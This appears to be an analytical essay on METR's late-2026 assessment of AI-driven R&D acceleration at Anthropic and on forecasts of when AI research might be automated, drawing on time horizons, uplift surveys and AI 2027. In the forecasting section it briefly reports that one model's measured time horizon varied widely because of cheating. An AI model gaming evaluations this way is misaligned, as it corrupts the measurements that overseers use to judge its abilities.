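A capability index can show that a company's models are improving faster, but not why. AI's help with research is one possible cause, but the company may also have bought chips faster, hired well or had one very good idea. Telling these apart takes records that companies normally keep secret. METR staff spent 11 weeks examining such records at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. On 5 November, METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

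### What METR asked and what it saw

METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up came from AI, and whether a bottleneck was likely to stop it. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR had already objected that the company overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

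Anthropic gave METR most of what it asked for. According to the extracts that thezvi quotes, this included:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and the amounts that agents spent on them;
- past figures for the efficiency of algorithms, data and chips;
- the computing power used in each area of training;
- headcount, and which staff were responsible for which advances;
- counts of code, and spending on AI agents over time;
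- surveys of how much AI helped each team, and internal documents on research that AI had done autonomously.

METR also interviewed about 15 key staff on a wide range of topics fixed in advance. The interviews didn't cover the most sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld information in a few cases. METR worked most closely with two Anthropic researchers, who collected data, did some of the analysis and commented on METR's. They probably saved METR from many misunderstandings. But an assessor who works this way depends on the company to point out which records matter, and could miss something the company's own researchers also missed.

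### About twice the earlier pace

Anthropic's capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

The estimate relies partly on three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* gives their codenames as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and says they finished training between July and October. Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the speed-up at 1.7. METR's figure is higher because it includes the newer models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The unreleased models make it much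 harder to argue that Mythos was a single jump in an otherwise steady pace. As thezvi points out, someone who looked only at released models could argue this.

METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, other sets of benchmarks and some of the models left out. Nearly every version gave a figure of around two, according to Luisa Rodriguez, who discussed the findings on a podcast from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. A single odd test or model is therefore unlikely to have produced the result. The repeated calculations do less to rule out faults that all the versions share, such as a reliance on tasks that are easy to grade.

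Taking the other evidence into account as well, METR thinks Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its staff disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project came to accept the twofold estimate, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German repost of METR's text.

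The estimate could be too high if Anthropic's early growth was unusually slow, or if messier work has sped up less than benchmark tasks. It could be too low because some growth rates appear to have risen again recently, and because the index has sometimes lagged behind what models achieve in practice. METR notes, for example, that growth in mathematics scores has not sped up much, although AI has started to solve famous open problems.

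### Why more chips can't explain it

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. Anthropic is certainly using more compute than it did a year ago, but it was also adding compute every year before that, and steady growth in compute helps produce a steady pace of progress. Compute could explain a faster pace only if its growth had sped up, and METR had the figures to check whether it had.

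Much of any large speed-up must therefore have other causes. In the example from Anthropic's policy, two years of progress in one means an 81-fold gain. If computing power still triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold instead of the usual threefold, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. If algorithms account for two-thirds of progress, as Greenblatt assumes, the figure is slightly smaller, at 2.5 years in one. METR had thought a large acceleration would be surprising because Anthropic would need far more of some other input to research.

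METR considered several candidates for that other input. The table matches each to the most relevant data that METR had:

| Possible cause | Relevant data | METR's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Faster growth in training compute | Computing power used in each area of training | Not the cause |
| A burst of hiring | Headcount, and advances credited to each person | May have helped start the speed-up, but can't explain why it lasted |
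| A new source of data, or one big breakthrough | Past figures for data and algorithmic efficiency | The same |
| AI's help with research | Surveys, interviews, counts of code, spending on agents | About 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 |

The argument depends on how long each cause would keep speeding up progress. A breakthrough gives a company a one-time gain, and it needs another to keep up the faster pace. AI's contribution can keep growing, because each new model may help more than the last. A speed-up that continues for a year therefore fits AI's help better than a single breakthrough. But several unrelated breakthroughs in a row would also look like a lasting speed-up, and a year is a short time to rule that out.

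Rodriguez cites the timing as evidence that AI contributed, since progress sped up at about the time Claude became good enough to write code by itself for hours. But METR thinks that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, when the speed-up began. If so, the timing is only weak evidence. The case for AI is stronger for the later months, when AI use was growing and the faster pace continued.

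### What the 80% means

If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace. METR considers the 80% figure very uncertain, and Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect. In informal Slack polls in October, users of the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

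Under Greenblatt's formula for converting uplift into overall progress, AI would have to make researchers about four times as productive to produce 80% of a doubling. A true uplift of 12 would make progress almost three times as fast, at the very top of METR's range. The polls point in the same direction as METR's estimate, but staff probably overestimated the uplift by a wide margin, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did.

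The interviews are more useful for showing how AI helps. One researcher told METR that Anthropic was finding promising directions because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks." In that account, people still suggest the ideas and choose between the results, while Claude reduces the effort each attempt takes. METR heard that most of the acceleration comes from this kind of assistance and not from research AI does alone, though staff saw early signs of autonomous contributions in several parts of the training process. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish summarised METR's view as that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training by itself.

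### The search for bottlenecks

METR looked for limits in algorithms, data, training compute and compute for experiments that could stop further progress over the next 12 months, and found no evidence of a significant one. It concluded that the risk of even faster acceleration was significant, and according to Rodriguez, it couldn't rule out a much faster pace within six months.

METR has little confidence in this finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and further detail may well change it again. Outsiders can't judge how finely balanced the question was because Anthropic redacted the analysis.

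Finding nothing that would stop progress also doesn't show that progress will accelerate. Suppose a company's computing power for experiments keeps growing at its present rate. Better AI would give researchers more ideas to test, but their capacity to test them would grow no faster than before. Progress would continue, perhaps at double the old pace, without accelerating further. A shortage of computing power might not be visible until AI had improved enough for the shortage to limit progress.

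METR's results make it likely that AI is speeding up overall progress at Anthropic, but they don't show whether the self-improvement loop is self-sustaining. METR has published no estimate of whether further gains will outpace the growing difficulty of research.

### Could the true figure be nearer 1.4?

The philosopher Toby Ord has offered another interpretation of the test scores. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and larger runs usually bring a one-off jump in ability. Rodriguez reports that, after allowing for that jump, Ord finds progress is only about 1.4 times as fast as before.

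A rough calculation with the scores from Anthropic's April chart shows how much one jump can raise the estimated pace. Mythos Preview was about 5.4 points above the old trend, which was rising by 15.5 points a year. Suppose Anthropic gained those 5.4 points all at once, halfway through the year, and otherwise improved steadily. A straight line fitted to evenly spaced scores from that year would overstate the steady pace by about 8 points a year. METR's estimate of 1.9 times the old pace is about 29 points a year, so removing 8 leaves 21, or 1.4 times the old pace. If the new line has to start where the old one ended, the result is nearer 1.5.

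Ord's reading is compatible with METR's finding on training compute, because compute can grow at a steady average rate but in uneven jumps. A one-year window that contains a big jump will look unusually steep. However, the years before October 2025 also included jumps to larger training runs. Removing the latest jump from the new rate but leaving earlier jumps in the old rate would make the speed-up look too small.

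After a one-off jump, progress should also return to its old pace. Public scores don't show such a return so far, since Anthropic's models kept improving at the faster pace on Epoch AI's index through November. The three unreleased models are also evidence against a return.

The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies instead that the scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion. They are the part of the evidence that Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and METR says the redacted evidence made it take the twofold figure more seriously. Shlegeris may well be right, but nobody outside the two organisations can check. The scores alone leave both 1.4 and 2 plausible.

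#### Comparing Anthropic with its rivals

Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' progress than with its own past progress. METR suggests two possible reasons. Anthropic may have been catching up, which is easier than leading because a company can learn from what has already worked elsewhere. Or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests.

On Epoch AI's scores, the size of the speed-up depends on the comparison. Anthropic gained roughly 24 points between Opus 4.5 and Fable 5.2, which were released about a year apart. That is 2.2 times its own earlier rate of 11 points a year, but 1.7 times the industry's rate of 14. Opus 4.5 was about four points below the industry's trend, and if that part of the gain is counted as catching up, the ratio to the industry's rate falls to about 1.4. This matches Ord's figure by coincidence, since the two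 come from different scores and different adjustments.

Karthik Tadepalli, the economist who estimated the returns to AI research, tried to check METR's result with public data. Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on it but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez. This gives the result some support, because Tadepalli was looking for a flaw and didn't have to trust Anthropic's records. But public scores can only help establish that Anthropic sped up. They show almost nothing about whether AI was the reason, so the 80% is still METR's judgement alone.

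### Evidence the public can't check

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages. Under their agreement, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't already public, while METR could freely publish its overall conclusions and disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material. The findings did depend on redacted material, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal.

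McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that the details of what is driving the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might show other companies how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is serious, because if METR had found a technique that doubled the pace of research, it would be reckless to publish it.

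That argument is stronger for techniques than for overall figures. Anthropic could probably publish the growth rate of its experimental computing power, or the range of estimates behind the 80%, without teaching a competitor much. It could also let a second evaluator or a government agency read the full report and say whether METR's conclusions follow. Thezvi would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic.

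For now, METR's judgement has to count as expert testimony. Thezvi says that the team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so it wasn't just confirming its initial view. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its assessments, although it does accept free access to models from AI companies. However, METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it, so another team with the same documents might have settled on 1.5.

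### "Less than a factor of 2"

In August, while METR was starting work, Anthropic published a risk report in which it said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2" and so had not reached the company's threshold. METR later calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers.

| Source | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's risk report, August | Less than 2 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | At least 1.5 |
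| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| METR, from Anthropic's private numbers | 1.97 |
| METR, index growth as of October | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, overall judgement | About 2 (1.3 to 3) |

A speed-up of 1.97 is less than a factor of 2, but no one can measure the pace of AI progress to within 2%. If the uncertainty around 1.97 was similar to that around METR's 1.9, there was almost an even chance that the true figure was already above 2. A reader of the August report would have had no reason to suspect this. KSL reports that METR, in a separate review of the report published on the same day as the main assessment, concluded that it "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

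Accounts of the August report also differ on the baseline Anthropic used. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. *AI hallucinating misleading information*, a blog post about the report, quotes a test against "pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" and says Anthropic's data showed capabilities growing faster than linearly.

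The two comparisons can give different answers. If METR's central estimates are right, Anthropic is going twice as fast as before and would be going 1.2 times as fast as before without AI. That makes it only about 1.7 times as fast as it would be without AI. Anthropic's policy requires a doubling on both comparisons. On these numbers the historical test is roughly met and the other isn't, although the uncertainty is large enough for either result to be wrong. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom thezvi quotes, thought that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

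Anthropic didn't have to resolve this, because its policy also counts expected acceleration. On 10 November, five days after METR's report, the company stated in an amended filing for its share sale that it had met the threshold. It based its decision on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" rather than on what it had observed in current models. Rodriguez notes that Anthropic did not say what it would do next, only that it was evaluating the implications. McCandlish had promised a report within weeks on the company's own analysis and new safety and security measures.

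Acting on an expected doubling is sensible when measurements arrive late. But it gives outsiders less to check than a published measurement would, because the company is relying on forecasts for models that nobody else has seen.

### Why Google DeepMind reported no speed-up

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, although one model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend. Google credited the higher score to more computing power and organisational investment.

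Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, sounded less cautious a month later. In an interview published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the remarks under the title *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*.

The two statements don't necessarily conflict. AI could be responsible for much of Google's recent progress while the pace stays the same, if the rest of the work has become harder. Releases can also become more frequent without capability rising faster, if each new model improves less on the last. Or something may have changed between the two dates. But if Kavukcuoglu meant that AI had made capabilities improve faster, either Google's October finding was already out of date or Google had missed the change.

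The contrast with Anthropic could have several explanations. One is that Anthropic may have started from a slower pace, which would make the same current pace a larger proportional speed-up. If two companies both now gain 28 points a year on the same index, but one used to gain 14 and the other 24, the first has doubled its pace and the second has sped up by only a sixth. Anthropic's models were behind the industry's trend in late 2025, so its earlier pace may have been low. Google also used its own index, with its own choice of tests, and METR's figure for Anthropic depended on including models that were only weeks out of training.

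Anthropic may also be getting more from AI than Google. Anthropic's Slack polls, its counts of merged code and the 26% of research that Claude leads all suggest that it uses AI very heavily. Google's 88% and Anthropic's 26% aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic counts Claude as leading even when a person corrects and approves the work. A company with more staff, older software and more layers of approval might also take longer to turn the same AI ability into faster research.

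Anthropic and Google may be looking at similar evidence and explaining it differently. When Mythos Preview scored above trend in April, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to human research, much as Google did with Argon. Later Anthropic models stayed on the steeper path, and METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Google had one model above its trend in October. Its next few models will show whether Argon was an exception, and an outside team with similar access to METR's could test Google's explanation as METR tested Anthropic's.

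## Extrapolating trends to a date

METR's investigation at Anthropic estimated how fast AI was improving. To turn that pace into a date, a forecaster also has to decide how much more AI has to improve. The usual method is to choose a measure of progress, fit a trend to it, pick the level that represents full research automation, and calculate when the trend reaches that level. The forecaster should then repeat the calculation with other plausible inputs to see how much the date changes.

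The most popular measure has been METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts. The AI Futures Project once called it the best benchmark available for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

### A worked example

METR estimated from tests in March 2026 that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Suppose a company could automate its research once a model had a horizon of one working month, or about 167 hours. That is 10.4 times as long as 16 hours, or 3.4 doublings away.

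Between 2019 and 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, looked only at models from 2024 and 2025 and found a doubling time of about 3.5 months (105 days).

| Horizon in March 2026 | Doublings needed | Time at 105 days each | Time at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | 4.3 | 15 months | 30 months |
| 16 hours | 3.4 | 12 months | 24 months |
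| 55 hours | 1.6 | 5.5 months | 11 months |

Starting from 16 hours, the model arrives in March 2027 or March 2028. The whole table covers September 2026 to September 2028.

The doubling time depends on which data points the forecaster uses. HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor* lists horizons of 4 minutes for Claude Opus 3 in early 2024, 90 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. On these figures, the doubling time was 2.7 months in the first year and 4 months in the second, so growth seems to be slowing. But METR's own figure for 3.7 Sonnet was 59 minutes, which changes the doubling times to 3.1 and 3.3 months and almost eliminates the slowdown.

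Newer measurements don't show which rate is right. The best model would have had a horizon of about 29 hours by June 2026 at the faster rate, or 22 at the slower one. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol that month ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 because of cheating. At the faster rate, the horizon would reach about 108 hours by the end of December. That is close to the 100 hours METR researcher Ajeya Cotra thought plausible by then, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*.

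METR may be unable to tell whether that happens, because its current tasks are unreliable above 16 hours. METR measured how long humans take on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the times for the rest are estimates. If the true times were half as long, the horizon would also halve, and the target date would be one doubling time later.

Another check is to convert a capability index into a time horizon. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* did this for Mythos Preview and got 87 hours, which would put a one-month horizon three to seven months away. But under Epoch AI's rough rule that five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, Mythos Preview's eight-point gain over Opus 4.6 gives only about 36 hours. Anthropic also reported that the model completed two of three research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours, but three tasks are too few to choose between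 these estimates.

The best evidence for the faster rate is an earlier forecast that proved too slow. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt calculated in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* that METR's trend would reach 16 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours about nine months earlier than that.

### What a month-long task leaves out

The one-month target is a convention. METR's original paper used it in 2025 to extrapolate that within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month, if the results carried over to real software work. Many readers took this as a forecast that AI could replace most workers. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that METR's tasks were tidy. On METR's 16-point messiness scale, the longer tasks averaged 3.2 and none scored above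 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

A forecaster can allow for this by requiring a longer horizon or a higher success rate. The next table again starts from 16 hours, except in the last row, which uses an 80% horizon. That row starts from about an hour and a half, which is Mythos Preview's 80% horizon if the ratio between its 80% and 50% horizons was the same as Opus 4.5's.

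| Target | Doublings needed | Date at 105 days each | Date at seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month, 50% success | 3.4 | March 2027 | March 2028 |
| One year, 50% success | 7.0 | March 2028 | April 2030 |
| Three years, 50% success | 8.6 | September 2028 | March 2031 |
| One year, 80% success | 10.4 | March 2029 | April 2032 |

At the faster rate, moving from one end of METR's measurement interval to the other shifts the projected date by about nine months. Changing the target from month-long tasks at 50% success to year-long tasks at 80% shifts it by two years, and nobody has data that show which target is right. Better measurements would therefore remove only a small part of the uncertainty.

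A different measure has the same problem. TasteVal, a test by P-Zero Research, measures how well AI designs experiments and interprets their results, which is closer to research judgement than coding. Its eight tasks come from real AI development, and 24 experts provided the human scores. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the experts at about a thirtieth of their cost per attempt, and AI's score on this kind of judgement has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, according to NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026). If matching the experts were the threshold for research automation, AI would already have passed it. But the test gives AI the problem to work on, so it doesn't measure how well AI chooses what to study.

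### Whether each doubling is easier than the last

The tables assume exponential growth, meaning that each doubling takes the same time. METR chose this curve because it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. It rejected an S-shaped curve because the data showed no slowdown, and without a slowdown, small differences in the data lead to very different estimates of where growth levels off.

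Some forecasters expect the length of tasks AI can complete to grow superexponentially, meaning that each doubling takes less time than the one before. One reason Todd discusses is that planning and correcting mistakes are general skills. A person who can run a one-year project can probably run a two-year project without learning much more. Going from one-minute tasks to two-minute tasks may have been a bigger step for AI.

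Steady improvement could have this effect. Suppose a model catches 80% of its serious mistakes, and each new version catches five percentage points more. The share it misses falls from 20% to 15%, then 10%, then 5%. If tasks fail only because of missed mistakes, the length of task it can complete grows by a third, then by half, and then doubles. The next version would miss nothing and could complete a task of any length.

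Greenblatt doubts that growth will become superexponential soon enough to affect the earliest forecast dates. Superexponential curves can fit the historical data, but only with somewhat overfitted parameters. Longer tasks also require more kinds of skill, so a model is more likely to lack one of them. Companies might therefore need AI that reliably completes year-long tasks before they could do without engineers. *METR Time Horizons* also includes a slower scenario, in which doubling times return to seven months by the end of 2026.

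Even a slight bend in the trend moves the projected date a lot over ten doublings. If every doubling takes 105 days, AI reaches the target of one year at 80% success in three years. If the first doubling takes 105 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, AI reaches the target in just under two years, and if each takes 10% more, in nearly five. The second doubling would take 95 days in the fast case and 116 in the slow one, a difference far too small for METR's present tests to detect.

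### AI 2027

The best-known forecast built from such inputs is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It describes month by month how AI might take over AI research. In the scenario, AI becomes a superhuman coder in March 2027, then over the following months automates the rest of the research and starts to outdo people at most other intellectual work.

The forecast behind the scenario extrapolated coding ability to estimate when AI would reach the first milestone, a superhuman coder. For each later stage, it estimated how long people would need to get there without AI, then divided that time by how much the AI available at that point would speed them up. A stage that would take people two years takes about ten weeks if AI makes progress ten times as fast. This is why most of the time in such forecasts passes before the first milestone.

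Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was close to the median forecast of its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when they began writing. Lifland also said that a detailed story is more useful for working out consequences but less likely to come true. His own median for a superhuman coder was 2030, later than the team's modeled date of December 2028, because he allowed for mistakes in the model. He now thinks 2030 looks closer to the truth.

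### The AI Futures Model

In December 2025 the group released a more detailed successor, the AI Futures Model. Its first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This falls short of full research automation, because people might still be choosing experiments and setting the research direction.

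The model tracks "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. The forecasters use a trend, originally METR's time horizon, to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. In the simulation, AI takes over more coding as effective compute grows, which speeds up research and makes effective compute grow faster. The forecasters run the simulation many times with different inputs to get a range of dates, and each forecaster adjusts that range for whatever the model leaves out.

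| Forecaster | Median, December 2025 | Median, April 2026 | Median, August 2026 | 80% range, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Late 2029 | Mid-2028 | November 2027 | January 2027 to April 2030 |
| Lifland | Early 2032 | Mid-2030 | January 2030 | June 2027 to October 2070 |
| Brendan Halstead | None | None | January 2029 | January 2027 to January 2050 |

The August dates assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. The April forecasts come from the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), which gives several reasons for the earlier dates. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time of time horizons from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 impressed him so much. With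 a four-month doubling time, that second change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

The assumed shape of the curve matters even more. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticizes a 33-parameter model because one parameter, which sets whether time horizons grow superexponentially, can move its date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model has 8 parameters and predicts 99% automation of AI research and development around 2032. A small model is easier to examine, but it leaves out effects that might matter. The large model's extra detail doesn't help much if one uncertain parameter can move its forecast by two decades.

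### Switching to uplift

By August the forecasters had largely accepted this criticism. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) said it was unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would need, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now give most weight to coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies.

Their simple version extrapolates uplift minus 1, because an uplift of 1 means that AI doesn't help at all. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That puts the Automated Coder in May 2028. Changing one input at a time gives:

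| Changed input | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|
| Target uplift of 32 instead of 20 | September 2028 |
| Current uplift of 4 instead of 2 | September 2027 |
| Current uplift of 1.2 instead of 2 | May 2029 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months instead of 5 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time of 10 months instead of 5 | Early 2030 |

Uplift improves on time horizons because the choice of target matters much less. However, uplift is harder to measure, and the doubling time comes mainly from what Anthropic's staff report. They put uplift at 1.25 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and 4 for Mythos Preview about seven months later. Uplift minus 1 grew twelvefold, which implies a doubling time of two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who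 thought growth was slower.

Kokotajlo argues that staff may exaggerate, but that this shouldn't affect the growth rate much unless they now exaggerate more than before. That is mostly right, but a small error in the early figure would change the growth rate a lot. If true uplift in September 2025 was 1.1, the starting gain above 1 was 0.1 instead of 0.25, and the doubling time is even shorter. The two surveys also differed, since the earlier figure is a median among 30 of the heaviest users of Anthropic's coding tool and the later one is a geometric mean from a broader poll.

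Staff in Anthropic's October 2026 polls reported an average uplift of about 12, according to The Indian Express. Growth from 4 in March to 12 in October implies a doubling time of nearly four months, and at that rate reported uplift would reach 20 in early 2027. But if staff overestimate their uplift, they could report 20 well before the company could do without its engineers.

The forecasters also extrapolated from revenue. The leading company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index, so they extended that relationship to the revenue an Automated Coder might bring in. They assumed that Anthropic's growth would slow from tenfold a year to between fivefold and sevenfold.

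All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three feed into the same model of effective compute and the same people chose the inputs. The AI Futures Project concedes in a footnote that its members may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing the inputs, but Lifland had already seen the simple uplift calculation.

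### Predicted speed-ups against measured ones

*AI 2027* put the speed-up from AI in October 2025 at a factor of about 1.25. Greenblatt thought at the time that it was about 1.1 or lower, and the AI Futures Project has since lowered its own estimate for the early part of the scenario. By January 2027 in the scenario, the newest model triples the pace of algorithmic research, up from the doubling its predecessor could achieve.

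METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, but this isn't directly comparable because it includes progress from larger training runs. If AI accounted for 80% of that doubling, Greenblatt's formula implies that algorithmic research was going about 2.2 times as fast, which is close to the scenario's figure for late 2026. According to thezvi, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 during the year. Thezvi considers METR's result several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

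The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario less favourably. In August it judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* predicted, up from about 65% in its April update. At 75% of the predicted pace, an Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027. The grade averages many predictions, including how much the public worries about AI, which was the scenario's largest error. It also predates METR's report on Anthropic's unreleased models. Events may therefore have lagged behind the scenario in many areas even if it was roughly right about how much AI speeds up research.

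### Working back from Anthropic's forecast

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work by themselves for days or weeks. Waiting until 2027 to check the forecast would leave no time to act on it if it were right. Greenblatt therefore worked backwards from the forecast to what should happen before then, a method known as back-casting.

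Greenblatt first made the prediction testable by requiring that powerful AI at least be able to do AI research and development with virtually no human help. The forecast would be wrong if, by the start of July 2027, AI obviously couldn't do this or automate most other remote scientific and office work.

Greenblatt took the relative timing of the earlier milestones from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI reaches a similar level in September 2027. Actual progress by October 2025 seemed to match the scenario's June 2025, so its remaining 27 months had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027. Each stage could therefore take only about 60% as long. The scenario has a superhuman coder arriving six months before powerful AI, so on the shorter timeline it has to arrive about 3.5 months before, in December 2026.

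Greenblatt also converted METR's time horizons into the length of engineering tasks that AI could complete inside a company, by guessing that the second figure is half the first. With that conversion, the milestones that have fallen due look like this:

| Due | What Anthropic's forecast required | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineers 1.3 times as fast | Probably a little slower than this |
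| March 2026 | Engineers 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes one-day tasks | Roughly met: half of Mythos Preview's 16 hours is one working day, and estimates of uplift ran from about 1.5 to 4 |
| June 2026 | Engineers almost 3 times as fast; AI usually completes two-week tasks | Speed-up possible, task length unproven: half of Sol's 11.3 hours is less than a day |
| September 2026 | Engineers 5 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks of many months | Speed-up possible, task length unproven |
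| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | Not met by early December |

The speed-up milestones have held up better than those about autonomy. By Greenblatt's formula, METR's estimates imply an uplift of about four at Anthropic by October, close to the September milestone. But METR found that most of the gain still came from AI assisting people. Anthropic's forecast therefore looked nearly on schedule for productivity but months behind for how much AI could do alone.

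Amodei's predictions about code were also too early. He expected AI to write 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and essentially all of it by about March 2026. In May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's merged code. As Greenblatt points out, though, the share of code that AI writes is a poor guide to productivity.

Greenblatt's own forecast was too slow. Greenblatt expected AI to be at about the level of the March 2026 milestone in December 2026, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI completing tasks of nearly a day. AI seems to have reached that level in the spring or summer. Greenblatt also put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at only 6%. The missed milestones support that low estimate, even though the forecast behind it was too slow.

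Back-casting lets people with very different expectations find out sooner whose forecast is closer. Greenblatt also wrote down in advance how much each outcome would change the forecast. If engineers had been three times as fast by June 2026 and AI had usually completed multi-week tasks, Greenblatt would have raised the chance of full research automation by early 2027 to about 20% and moved the median to mid-2029. The weakness is that the milestones depend on an assumed path, so a company that expected a sudden breakthrough in early 2027 could miss every one of them and still be right.

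Even full automation of engineering wouldn't necessarily mean that powerful AI was about to arrive. Greenblatt estimates that making engineers ten times as fast might make AI progress only about 70% faster, and that powerful AI could arrive one to four years after automated engineering.

### Extrapolating the share of research that Claude leads

The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads seems to avoid the problem of choosing a target, since it can't go above 100%. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Benjamin Todd, quoted by thezvi, extrapolated Anthropic's data and concluded that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and might be close to automating it fully by the end of that year.

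With only two readings, the choice of curve determines the answer. Starting from 1% in February:

| Curve through the two readings | Claude leads half the work | Claude leads 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | October 2026 | November 2026 |
| S-shaped (logistic) | October 2026 | February 2027 |
| Straight line | February 2027 | December 2027 |

The exponential curve can't last, because it would pass 100% in November 2026. An S-shaped curve is the usual choice for a share, but it assumes that the last tasks are as easy to hand over as the first. The straight line has no particular justification, but it comes closest to Todd's dates. Since the February share was below 1%, the true S-shaped curve could be steeper than the one in the table.

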